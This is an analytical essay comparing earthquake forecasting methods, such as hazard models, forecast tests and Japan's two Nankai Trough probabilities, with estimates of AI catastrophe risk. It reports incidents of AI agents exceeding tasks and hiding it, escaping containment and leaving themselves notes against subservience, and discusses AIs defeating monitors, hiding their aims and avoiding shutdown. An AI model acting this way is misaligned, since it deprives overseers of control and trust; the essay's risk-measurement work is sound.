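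The number 19 is not a count of events either. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report that covers 27 occasions on which a model in training left itself notes not to be subservient, and another that covers "many" similar occasions. The OECD's monitor has the same problem, since its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) combines breaches at several companies.

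Measuring the size of incidents is harder still. OpenAI labelled two of the four cases it added in October "critical", but the label doesn't show how much worse they were than the others. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases from several companies, has a more useful scale. It grades how far an agent exceeded its task, and how well it hid this, by the level of oversight people would have needed to catch or stop it. This is close to ranking incidents by how hard it is to regain control. But the compilers picked 18 of the 44 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in their own tests, so the ratio of severe to mild cases partly reflects their choices. They also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

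A catalogue that could support a frequency-size law would need:

- a fixed rule for what counts as one incident
- the dates on which each incident happened and on which someone discovered it
- a severity scale that different assessors apply in the same way
- the hours of operation from which the incidents came, and the share that the developer monitored
- every incident above a stated severity, including those that safeguards stopped

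*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers also keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out the cause. Even with all this information, 19 incidents would be too few to estimate the frequency of much larger events. If the exponent estimated from them were 1, its standard error would be 0.23. Between one standard error below and one above, the estimated frequency of events 10,000 times larger would vary seventyfold.

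### Whether a catastrophe would follow the same law

Even with a better catalogue, small AI incidents might be a poor guide to catastrophes. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* states that a power law implies "no qualitative difference between large and small events". That is a reasonable assumption for most earthquakes, since a large rupture is a small one that kept going, but an AI catastrophe might require something that no small incident has involved.

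None of the agents in the catalogue of 44 effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. If a catastrophe requires an AI that can defeat monitoring, a thousand failures by weaker systems may be almost no help in estimating its probability. The exponent would apply only to accidents that people can stop, and the catastrophe would come from a different process with its own rate.

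Earthquake models can also fail in this way. *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (Li, Zhang and Sornette, 2025) gives the magnitude 8 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 as an example. Standard ETAS models don't include the slow build-up of strain on particular faults, so they may assign almost no probability to a great earthquake that is physically plausible but has no precedent in the record.

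The law could just as well overstate the danger, because people respond to large events. During the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, companies that had not yet been infected switched off their computers. Henderson and colleagues give this as an example of feedback that limits losses. The same response might contain an AI failure, unless the AI could prevent people from switching it off.

Others think near misses are informative even if catastrophes are different, because a catastrophe would probably have to begin with the same steps. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. Developers can measure the first by logging failures they catch in time. Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting such failures for decades, while AI in healthcare and content moderation has nothing as standardised.

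Suppose a developer logs 1,000 attempts by its agents to leave a restricted system. The first safeguard fails to stop 100 of them, the second fails to stop ten of those, and the third stops all ten. The first two safeguards each fail about 10% of the time, but ten successes are weak evidence that the third is reliable, because a safeguard that failed 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of stopping all ten. The developer can say that fewer than about three in 1,000 attempts would succeed, but not whether the true figure is two or practically zero.

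The near misses have narrowed the problem to one unknown step. This helps most when people can also test that last step, as they can with a lock or a filter. It helps less when the last step is what a much more capable AI would do after escaping. The estimates for the first two safeguards would also become invalid when a new model learned to get past them.

### How seismologists test their forecasts

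The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international project that tests competing forecasts under the same rules and with the same data. In its most demanding test, called a prospective test, scientists fix a forecast and then compare it with earthquakes recorded afterwards. EFEHR's *European Forecast Testing Center* describes open software for these experiments, as well as new experiments under way in Italy, Switzerland and across Europe.

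In a pseudo-prospective test, scientists run a model on past years and give it only the data from before each forecast. This is quicker than a prospective test, but the model's builders already know what happened and may have designed it accordingly. Li and colleagues regard such tests as preparation for prospective ones, or a complement to them.

The event-count test, or N-test, checks whether the number of earthquakes that occurred is consistent with the forecast. If a forecast implies ten earthquakes and 18 occur, the chance of 18 or more is about 1.4% if earthquakes are independent. Aftershocks make high counts more common than that, so testers have to allow for clustering. Because the test uses only the total count, a forecast can pass even if it puts every earthquake in the wrong place.

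Information gain compares two forecasts in more detail. Each scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the gain is the difference between the totals. Suppose a constant-rate forecast gives the town a 0.1% chance of an earthquake every week. A rival gives the same figure except in 50 weeks after tremors, when it says 1%, and an earthquake occurs in one of those 50. The rival gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.30 for the earthquake and loses 0.009 for each of the 49 quiet weeks:

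2.30 − (49 × 0.009) = 1.86

Since exp(1.86) is 6.4, the observed outcome was 6.4 times as probable under the rival forecast. Without the earthquake, the rival would have scored only 0.45 lower, too little to discredit it. Forecasts of rare events are hard to tell apart until some events occur, so small earthquakes, which are more common, are very valuable for testing.

### Italy's results

Spassiani and colleagues tested the Italian system on the 172 earthquakes from 2013 to 2020. The system's weekly forecasts overlap, so they adapted the event-count test by counting the combinations of place and week with at least one earthquake. They compared the real count, 151, with the counts in 10,000 outcomes simulated from the system's own probabilities. The real count was near the top of the simulated range, so the system had forecast too few of these combinations.

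The shortfall came mainly from the 2016 and 2017 sequence in central Italy, and the team attributes it to aftershocks missing from the record after the sequence's strongest earthquakes. When they left out one day of data after each of the six strongest, the number of forecasts that were clearly too low fell from 63 to 41, and the forecasts around the town of Norcia agreed with the record again. This supports their explanation, although 41 is still a lot.

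The system was much better at showing where earthquakes were likely. An alarm wherever the weekly probability exceeded 1 in 10,000 would have covered about 5% of all places and weeks and caught about 80% of the earthquakes. Catching 95% would have required alarms covering 24% of places and weeks, with more than 4,000 false alarms for each correct one.

Which model is best depends on the test. *Probabilistic earthquake forecasting in Italy* (Biondini, Gasperini and Lolli, 2026) compared ETAS and EEPAS with four models that raise alarms after certain precursor signals, using Italian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2012 to 2023. ETAS and EEPAS tended to do better on CSEP's tests, which score probabilities, while the alarm-based models generally did better on measures designed for alarms. Scientists who choose the score after seeing the results could make either kind of model appear better.

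Even when testers use a single score, the way they handle the few most extreme events can decide how models rank, and for AI these are the events that matter most. Li and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations for each monthly forecast in south-western China, and sometimes more earthquakes occurred than in any simulation. If a model gives such an outcome a probability of zero, its score is minus infinity. Testers can extend the distribution with a power law, assign a small fixed probability or leave the case out, and the ranking of the models was sensitive to this choice.

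### Testing the parts of an AI risk model

Nobody can prospectively test a forecast of human extinction, but an AI risk model also contains quantities that change every year. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, for example, implied 128 successful attacks a year from about 2,000 attempts. If those inputs were exactly right and attacks were independent, the count would fall between about 106 and 150 in 95% of years, so 300 successes would show that the inputs or the independence assumption were wrong.

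But at the same success rate, the modellers' range of 75 to 20,000 attempts means between 5 and 1,280 successes, so almost any count would be consistent with it. Information gain is a better test here than pass or fail, because a forecaster scores higher for a narrower range that turns out to be right.

Modellers should also test each input separately. If there were twice as many attempts, each half as likely to succeed, there would still be 128 successes, but a defence that worked only against frequent, clumsy attacks would be much more useful. Jackson and colleagues list validating AI risk models among the field's open problems. They also found no agreement on what counts as "state of the art" risk modelling, which the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI asks developers to use.

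AI adds a difficulty that seismologists mostly don't have. By the time researchers have counted a year of attacks, criminals will be using newer models, so the result will be an outdated measure of the danger. It can still show whether the method and the experts who supplied the estimates deserve trust next time.

### The forecasters' own records

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest test of such experts so far. Its 169 participants estimated the probability of human extinction and of many nearer-term events. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and most of the others were experts on particular risks.

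In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

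These four misses are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four questions. Together they count for more than a single miss but much less than four independent ones.

A newer panel made a similar mistake. In another 2025 study by the institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. The estimated increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, which a government would need in order to decide on safeguards, has not been tested.

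Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of several hundred experts every month. Frequent surveys build a track record faster and make it easier to see whether forecasters correct their mistakes. The experts' errors about AI progress are a good reason to give less weight to their predicted dates for future capabilities, and to doubt any low estimate of risk that depends on slow progress.

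Accuracy on short-term questions is a poor reason to replace one P(doom) with another. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their probability of extinction. Two forecasters could have identical records on benchmarks, cyberattacks and laboratory tests and still give probabilities that differ a hundredfold for a very capable AI escaping human control, because none of those questions tests that belief.

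Seismologists face a milder version of this problem, since success with magnitude 4 earthquakes doesn't prove that a model works at magnitude 8. But they can combine records from every active region and wait a few years for more large earthquakes. AI forecasters can't combine records this way for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe.

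## When models and experts disagree

Tests on small earthquakes can rule out some forecasting models, but several usually pass, and these may give very different probabilities for the largest earthquakes. Seismologists can either average those probabilities or publish them side by side. AI forecasters face the same choice, but their estimates differ much more, with some experts considering a catastrophe hundreds of times as likely as others do.

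### Logic trees

A logic tree is a diagram with a fork for each question that experts disagree about. Each branch at a fork is a possible answer, and analysts give it a weight based on how much they trust it. The weights at each fork add up to 100%.

Suppose experts disagree about two parts of the town's hazard curve. Some think source B, the long fault, has 0.002 large earthquakes a year, while others put the rate at 0.006. There are also two models of shaking. In the stronger one, the chance that an earthquake shakes the town at more than 0.25 g is 20% instead of 13% for source A, and 55% instead of 40% for source B. The analysts put a weight of 60% on the lower rate and 70% on the weaker shaking. Multiplying the weights along each path gives four complete models:

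| Source B's yearly rate | Shaking | Weight | Chance of more than 0.25 g in 50 years |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.002 | Weaker | 42% | 10% |
| 0.002 | Stronger | 18% | 14% |
| 0.006 | Weaker | 28% | 17% |
| 0.006 | Stronger | 12% | 23% |

The combined probability is the weighted average, which here is 14%:

P(H) = Σᵢ πᵢ × P(H | Mᵢ)

H is the event, here shaking above 0.25 g. πᵢ is the weight of model *i*, and P(H | Mᵢ) is the probability of H under model *i*. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking produces four hazard curves and an average curve. An engineer can use the average curve as if it came from a single model.

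The average doesn't show how far apart the models are. Two equally weighted models that gave 1% and 27% would also average 14%, so analysts often publish the spread of the curves as well.

### Japan's two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough has had at least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 to 9 since the year 684, most recently in the 1940s. Until September 2025 the Japanese government put the chance of another within 30 years at about 80%. It then replaced this figure with two ranges, 60% to 90% or more and 20% to 50%. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025) explains why.

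The old figure depended on how far the ground at Murotsu harbour rises in each Nankai earthquake. The forecasters assumed that a larger rise meant a larger release of strain and therefore a longer wait for the next earthquake. This "time-predictable" model gave an average wait of 88.2 years from the last earthquake, ending in the mid-2030s.

The harbour records are much less certain than that figure suggests. The new estimates put the rise at 1.83 metres in 1707 and 1.13 metres in 1854, and the next earthquakes came 147 and 91 years later. That is about 80 years per metre in both cases, so the 1.02 metres of 1946 would mean a wait of about 82 years. But the 1854 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.52 metres. A calculation from that earthquake alone, with the rise varied by one standard deviation either way, gives a wait after 1946 of between 56 and 152 years. The Asia Business Daily's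 *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports criticism that the old documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground.

The higher range comes from a new model that still uses the harbour records but allows for their errors and for strain that builds up unevenly. According to the STAR-E Project (2025), the method builds on 2002 research by Ogata, the statistician who proposed the ETAS model. The forecasters ran 100,000 calculations with different plausible values and published a range that contains 70% of the results. Even if the model is right, there is a 30% chance that the correct probability lies outside the range.

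The lower range comes from a renewal model that uses only the dates of past earthquakes, the method Japan uses for most other offshore faults. The six earthquakes since 1361 came about 117 years apart on average, and only about 79 years had passed since the last one, so this model gives a lower probability of another earthquake soon.

The government had published a similar calculation in 2013, which gave 10% to 30%, but only in its explanatory notes. Experts and members of parliament later questioned why it wasn't in the main text. The committee now gives both ranges because it can't say which model is scientifically better. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) notes that nothing had happened at the fault to prompt the change.

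The models differ most over short periods. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026) gives these figures:

| Period from January 2026 | With harbour records | With dates only |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 years | almost 0% to 40% | 0.2% to 10% |
| 20 years | 20% to 80% | 7% to 30% |
| 30 years | 60% to 90% or more | 20% to 50% |
| 50 years | about 90% or more | 60% to 90% |
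| 100 years | 90% or more | 90% or more |

Anyone planning a sea wall to last a century can ignore the disagreement, while an insurer setting premiums for the next ten years can't.

JST warns readers not to merge the two 30-year ranges into "20% to 90%". A logic tree would average them instead. With equal weights and the midpoints of the ranges, 75% and 35%, the average is 55%, which lies outside both ranges. That is a reasonable probability for someone who trusts the two models equally, but it would hide how much depends on the records of a single harbour.

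### How people received the two figures

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *広報検討部会（第８回）における主なご指摘概要と対応の方向性案* records that a communications panel advising the government had feared people would wrongly conclude the danger had fallen. Panel members also thought the public mainly wanted to know whether to do anything differently.

Local officials reacted much as the panel had feared. According to Tokyo Weekender, Shizuoka mayor Takashi Namba called the gap between the figures "extremely confusing", and the mayor of Tokoname worried that residents would take fewer precautions. An official from Kochi expected to focus on the higher figure.

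The government had recommended much the same. It wanted local authorities to tell residents that the fault was in Rank III, the highest of its three danger levels, which covers 30-year probabilities of 26% or more. If they had to give a number, it wanted them to stress the higher range, on the principle that people should act when in doubt. Both models put the fault in Rank III, although the lower range starts at 20%, which is below the threshold.

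This advice makes the message simpler, but it mixes a scientific judgement with a precautionary one. A resident who hears only "60% to 90% or more" can't tell that the committee chose that range for safety and considers the lower range equally well supported. The subheading of the South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (July 2026) gave only the higher range as the government's estimate. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *広報検討部会における議論の進め方（事務局案）* has since proposed reconsidering why and how officials publish probabilities.

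### The dispute over PSHA

Both Nankai models could be wrong. Japan's official forecasts for the coast off Tohoku had not allowed for an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9.0 that struck in March 2011. In 2008 the Wenchuan earthquake killed almost 70,000 people in a part of China that hazard maps had shown as only moderately dangerous.

In 2017 Francesco Mulargia, Philip Stark and Robert Geller questioned whether anyone should still use PSHA. Mulargia and Geller had co-written *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* twenty years earlier, so they rejected prediction without accepting its usual replacement. Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026), in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, cite them for the point that many hazard models remain in use without having been validated, because nobody has formally rejected them. Large earthquakes are too rare to test the models properly. If a site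 has a 10% chance of strong shaking in 50 years, seismologists would need more than 1,400 years of records to expect even three examples.

Zaccagnino and Sornette add that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose three models give the town probabilities of 9%, 10% and 11%, while the true figure is 30%. The spread suggests an uncertainty of about one percentage point, but the error is about 20 points. A logic tree measures only the spread, so it misses any error the models share, such as the common failure to account for how an earthquake can relieve stress on a neighbouring fault.

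One proposed remedy is to score each model from 0 to 1 on several criteria, such as whether it fits measured ground movements, and to give low-scoring models less weight. People would still have to choose how to combine the scores. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three equally important criteria falls short of the ideal score of 1 by 0.33 on average, but by 0.7 if only the worst score counts. The weights would still depend on judgement, but the reasons for them would be easier to see.

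Defenders of PSHA reply that a single earthquake can't show a hazard map to be wrong. If 1,000 places each have a 10% chance of exceeding a certain level of shaking in 50 years, about 100 of them should exceed it. Critics who examine a map only after a disaster are looking at one of those places. A fair test would count all 1,000 and allow for one earthquake shaking many neighbouring places at once.

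Defenders of probabilistic hazard assessment blame the inputs instead of the method. The Tohoku forecast was wrong because its list of possible earthquakes stopped at too low a magnitude, and any calculation based on that list would also have been wrong. This is true, but people who rely on the hazard map see only the final estimate, without the list behind it.

Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan, who had chaired the commission on earthquake forecasting, replied more constructively in 2014 by proposing to test the whole collection of models together. If the models imply that between 60 and 140 of the 1,000 places will exceed the level, but 300 do, seismologists should reject the entire set rather than just adjust the weights. This test would detect the shared errors that worry Zaccagnino and Sornette, though only after enough places had shaken strongly.

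The main alternative to PSHA is to plan for the largest plausible earthquake, which Japan also does. Its estimate of up to 298,000 deaths from a Nankai earthquake comes from a magnitude 9 scenario and doesn't depend on either 30-year range. But planning for the worst case leaves out how likely it is, and someone still has to decide how large an earthquake is plausible.

The defenders have the better argument about moderate shaking, which happens often enough to test the estimates. The critics are right that nobody can directly check estimates of the shaking that engineers expect once in 10,000 years, which matters for nuclear power stations. AI catastrophe is closer to this rare shaking than to moderate shaking.

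### Estimates of extinction from AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a four-stage process that ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to score the answers, the organisers rewarded people for correctly guessing what the other participants would say. The median estimates were:

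| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Few people changed their minds during months of argument, even with prizes for persuasion.

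The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates, with medians of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. Hadshar notes that this may indicate accuracy, but may also reflect how well superforecasters know one another's opinions. This group included only five experts. All the answers predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

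In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. The "concerned" group were all experts in relevant fields, and the "sceptics" were mostly superforecasters. They discussed the arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and neither group moved far towards the other. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes this 250-fold difference as its starting point.

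The institute had chosen people for their opposing views, so the 250-fold gap doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree. But the reasons for the gap are clear. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics gave weight to how slowly societies usually change. The concerned group were also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments.

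The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was about what would happen soon, as with the two Nankai models.

The method used to combine the estimates hardly matters at Nankai, but it matters a great deal when they are this far apart. A simple average of 25% and 0.1% is 12.6%, almost entirely because of the higher figure. Logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds, gives 1.8%. The first result is seven times the second, and neither method takes into account which group is better informed.

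### Should these numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but AI extinction has none. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids with the help of data on thousands of small impacts, but no such theory exists for how AI and society will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only by pointing to their record on other questions.

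Narayanan and Kapoor think even an excellent forecasting record would be weak evidence that someone's estimates of tiny risks are accurate. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If their questions cover the full range of probabilities from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

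That result depends on the mixture of questions. Suppose a tournament included only events with a true probability of one in a million. A forecaster who gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance would be implying a 95% chance that at least one would happen. When none did, the exaggeration would be fairly clear. Forecasters could run such tests, but success with 300 rare events of other kinds would still be little evidence of accuracy about AI.

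Their strongest point concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build owes them a reason they can examine, and "experts feel that it's about 3%" hardly gives them one. Officials can also be misled by such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should work acceptably whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

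### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the numbers but want more of them. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

- The evidence guarantees only one star, so your **Belief** is 1/6, or 17%.
- Two sides definitely have no star, so the **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6, or 67%.
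- A third of the sides you have seen have stars, so a reasonable **probability** is 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. It would disappear if you could turn the die over, but the roll would still be random.

An expert on AI could answer in the same form by dividing 100% between evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). He shows that the two groups in the 2023 exercise could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe:

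| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

If these figures were right, the participants would be arguing about how much reason there is to feel safe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them for such figures, and their known reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

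The table also shows how sensitive the probabilities can be to small changes in evidence. The concerned group's 25% is the ratio of two tiny quantities, and if their evidence against catastrophe fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, their probability would double to 50%. Plausibility, by contrast, is close to 100% for any disaster that nobody has found a reason to rule out. A measure that gives nearly every unfamiliar danger a high score can't help governments choose between dangers, although Lohn expects that such large numbers might lead them to act more aggressively.

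Combining experts' judgments is harder still. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always right, that some give paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. His practical advice, which doesn't require the mathematics, is that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the danger.

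### Evidence that fits both sides

The evidence so far may not be enough to bring the two groups together, though more evidence normally would. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. In the first, a capable AI would hide its aims until it could take control, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year. In the second, developers find and correct such faults in time, and the chance is 0.01% a year. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% under the first view and 99.9% under the second. By Bayes' rule, ten such years would lower confidence in the first view from 50% to 90.4 / (90.4 + 99.9), or 47.5%.

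Other news can even widen disagreement. When an AI finds thousands of flaws in widely used software, a worried observer sees a dangerous new ability, while a calm one sees a better tool for defenders.

One objection is that people can calculate the probability of things that have never happened. If astronomers on a planet that nothing had ever hit saw a Moon-sized object heading towards them, they would work out their chance of extinction from physics. By the same reasoning, people can learn about AI catastrophe from what they know of algorithms, economics and politics.

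Astronomers tracking an object agree about gravity, so each new observation narrows their estimate of its path, and they all revise their forecasts in the same direction. People disagree about the mechanism of AI catastrophe, so they can accept all the same observations and still draw opposite conclusions.

The reply is convincing about quiet years, because both sides expect them, but less convincing as a claim about evidence in general. If a capable AI would hide its aims, researchers can look for signs of this now, such as models that behave worse when their inputs suggest nobody is watching. Resolving the disagreement depends on whether the two sides commit in advance to what would change their estimates. They could name an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI secretly gaining control of $100 million worth of computing power, and state how far it would change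 those estimates.

The institute tried this in a 2023 exercise. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR would report before 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a yes might have a larger effect, but it suggests that no single test result will resolve the disagreement.

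### Deciding without agreement

Some people defend subjective probabilities by arguing that decisions require them. A regulator who approves a new model is treating the risk as low enough, even if no one has written down a figure. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth buying only if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than one percentage point. Anyone who decides whether to buy it without estimating the reduction is still implicitly assuming that the reduction is above or below that threshold.

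Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize estimates of AI catastrophe risk, do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and Lohn, another critic, wants officials to keep asking for them. All three object that a number given alone looks better supported than it is.

Widely different forecasts may also support the same decision. Both Nankai ranges put the fault in the same danger rank, so the advice to residents was the same. In the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%, yet Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between the risks to humanity. They would probably not have agreed on a measure as drastic as halting AI development, for which the difference between their forecasts could be decisive.

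### Outcomes nobody has imagined

A logic tree can leave out possibilities, just as a list of AI scenarios can. In 2001 Japan's forecasters expected the largest Nankai earthquake to be about magnitude 8.5, according to the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026). They raised this to around 9 only after the Tohoku earthquake showed that one that large could happen in Japan. Changing the weights in a logic tree could not have made this correction, because the tree would have had no branch for a magnitude 9 earthquake.

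Analysts can add a branch for "none of these models is right", which works like the leak term in a Bayesian network. Suppose they give it a weight of 10%, and their other models all give a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance in the extra branch could be anything from 0 to 50%, the total lies between 0.9% and 5.9%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the branch they know nothing about.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. To keep moving events from the third group to the second, it proposes that one team regularly write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

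The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed terrorism scenarios. One scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues think such detail can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an underwriter can see how many separate things would have to go wrong.

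Vivid stories can also make unlikely events seem more likely, which is one reason to have different people write the scenarios and underwrite them. The underwriters of an AI scenario would face the same difficulty as the forecasters in the tournament. Insurers know what explosives do and how caesium spreads, but they have no comparable knowledge of an AI that has escaped human control.

### What a hazard format would change

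A survey after the tournament provides a small test of whether dividing up the question brings people closer. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% among the superforecasters who replied and 2% among the experts, a ninefold gap. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold gap. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, most of which is about what would happen afterwards.

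A single P(doom) from each group could not have revealed this. A hazard format would divide the estimates further, by kind of harm, period and safeguard, and disagreement about some of these should shrink. People who disagree about how often AI-assisted break-ins succeed, for example, can count break-ins. But they have nothing comparable to count when they disagree about whether a very capable AI would deceive its developers and defeat every attempt to stop it, and their estimates could stay hundreds of times apart however carefully they fill in the rest of the tree. On present evidence, a hazard format would mostly show where the disagreement about extinction lies, and would reduce it only for the parts that someone can measure.

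## Acting on a low probability

Even when experts agree on a probability, someone has to decide what to do about it. Suppose every seismologist tells the mayor that the chance of a destructive earthquake this week is 0.1%. That is ten times the usual figure, but there is still a 99.9% chance that there won't be one.

### Permanent and temporary protection

Engineers use long-term hazard estimates to write building codes, which protect people no matter when an earthquake strikes. Short-term probabilities can only guide temporary measures, such as moving people out of weak buildings for a few nights.

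Permanently strengthening the town's 1,000 old stone houses would reduce the expected number of collapses over 50 years from 50 to 10. Suppose the work costs €50 million, and each collapse would kill one person and destroy €200,000 of property. The work would then save an expected 40 lives and €8 million of property, at a net cost of about €1 million per life.

Strengthening an old building is not always worth the cost. *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Douglas and Azarbakht, 2020) reports that the benefits are often barely above the cost or below it, except for the weakest buildings and those with many occupants. Across eight studies of measures against earthquakes, the benefits averaged three times the cost but ranged from 0.08 to 15.6 times.

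### The cost-loss rule

Builders can't strengthen a house in the week after a tremor, so the mayor needs a way to choose between quicker measures. A measure costs C whether or not the earthquake comes. Without it, the town suffers an avoidable loss L with probability *p*, or *p* × L on average. The measure is therefore worth taking when:

p × L > C

L includes only what the measure would save. An evacuation saves people but not their houses, so L excludes the value of the houses. Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, C / L. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) combined eruption forecasts with this kind of cost-benefit analysis to decide when to evacuate people around Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, and other researchers then adapted the method to earthquakes.

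Suppose the town has 100,000 people, and evacuating them costs €100 per person per day, or €70 million for a week. If the earthquake has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill 300 people, the evacuation saves an expected 0.3 lives, at a cost of about €233 million per expected life saved.

The mayor could instead move only the 2,000 people in the stone houses, who would account for half the deaths. Or the town could spend €50,000 advising people to sleep away from heavy furniture and go outside after a strong tremor, which might save 15 lives.

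| Measure for one week | Cost | Lives saved if the earthquake comes | Cost per expected life, 0.1% chance | Cost per expected life, 1% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evacuate everyone | €70 million | 300 | €233 million | €23 million |
| Evacuate the stone houses | €1.4 million | 150 | €9.3 million | €0.9 million |
| Give advice | €50,000 | 15 | €3.3 million | €0.3 million |

When there are several options, including doing nothing, *Operational (short-term) earthquake loss forecasting in Italy*, by Iervolino, Chioccarelli and colleagues, recommends adding the cost of each one to the loss that officials would still expect after taking it, and choosing the lowest total. If the mayor values a life at €5 million and the chance is 1%, the totals are €15 million for doing nothing, €14.3 million for giving advice, €8.9 million for evacuating the stone houses and €70 million for evacuating everyone.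 At 0.1%, giving advice is narrowly the best choice.

Iervolino's group also built an experimental system that estimates the expected losses for the following week, measured in collapsed buildings, injuries and deaths. It combines Italy's weekly earthquake forecasts with census data on buildings and residents.

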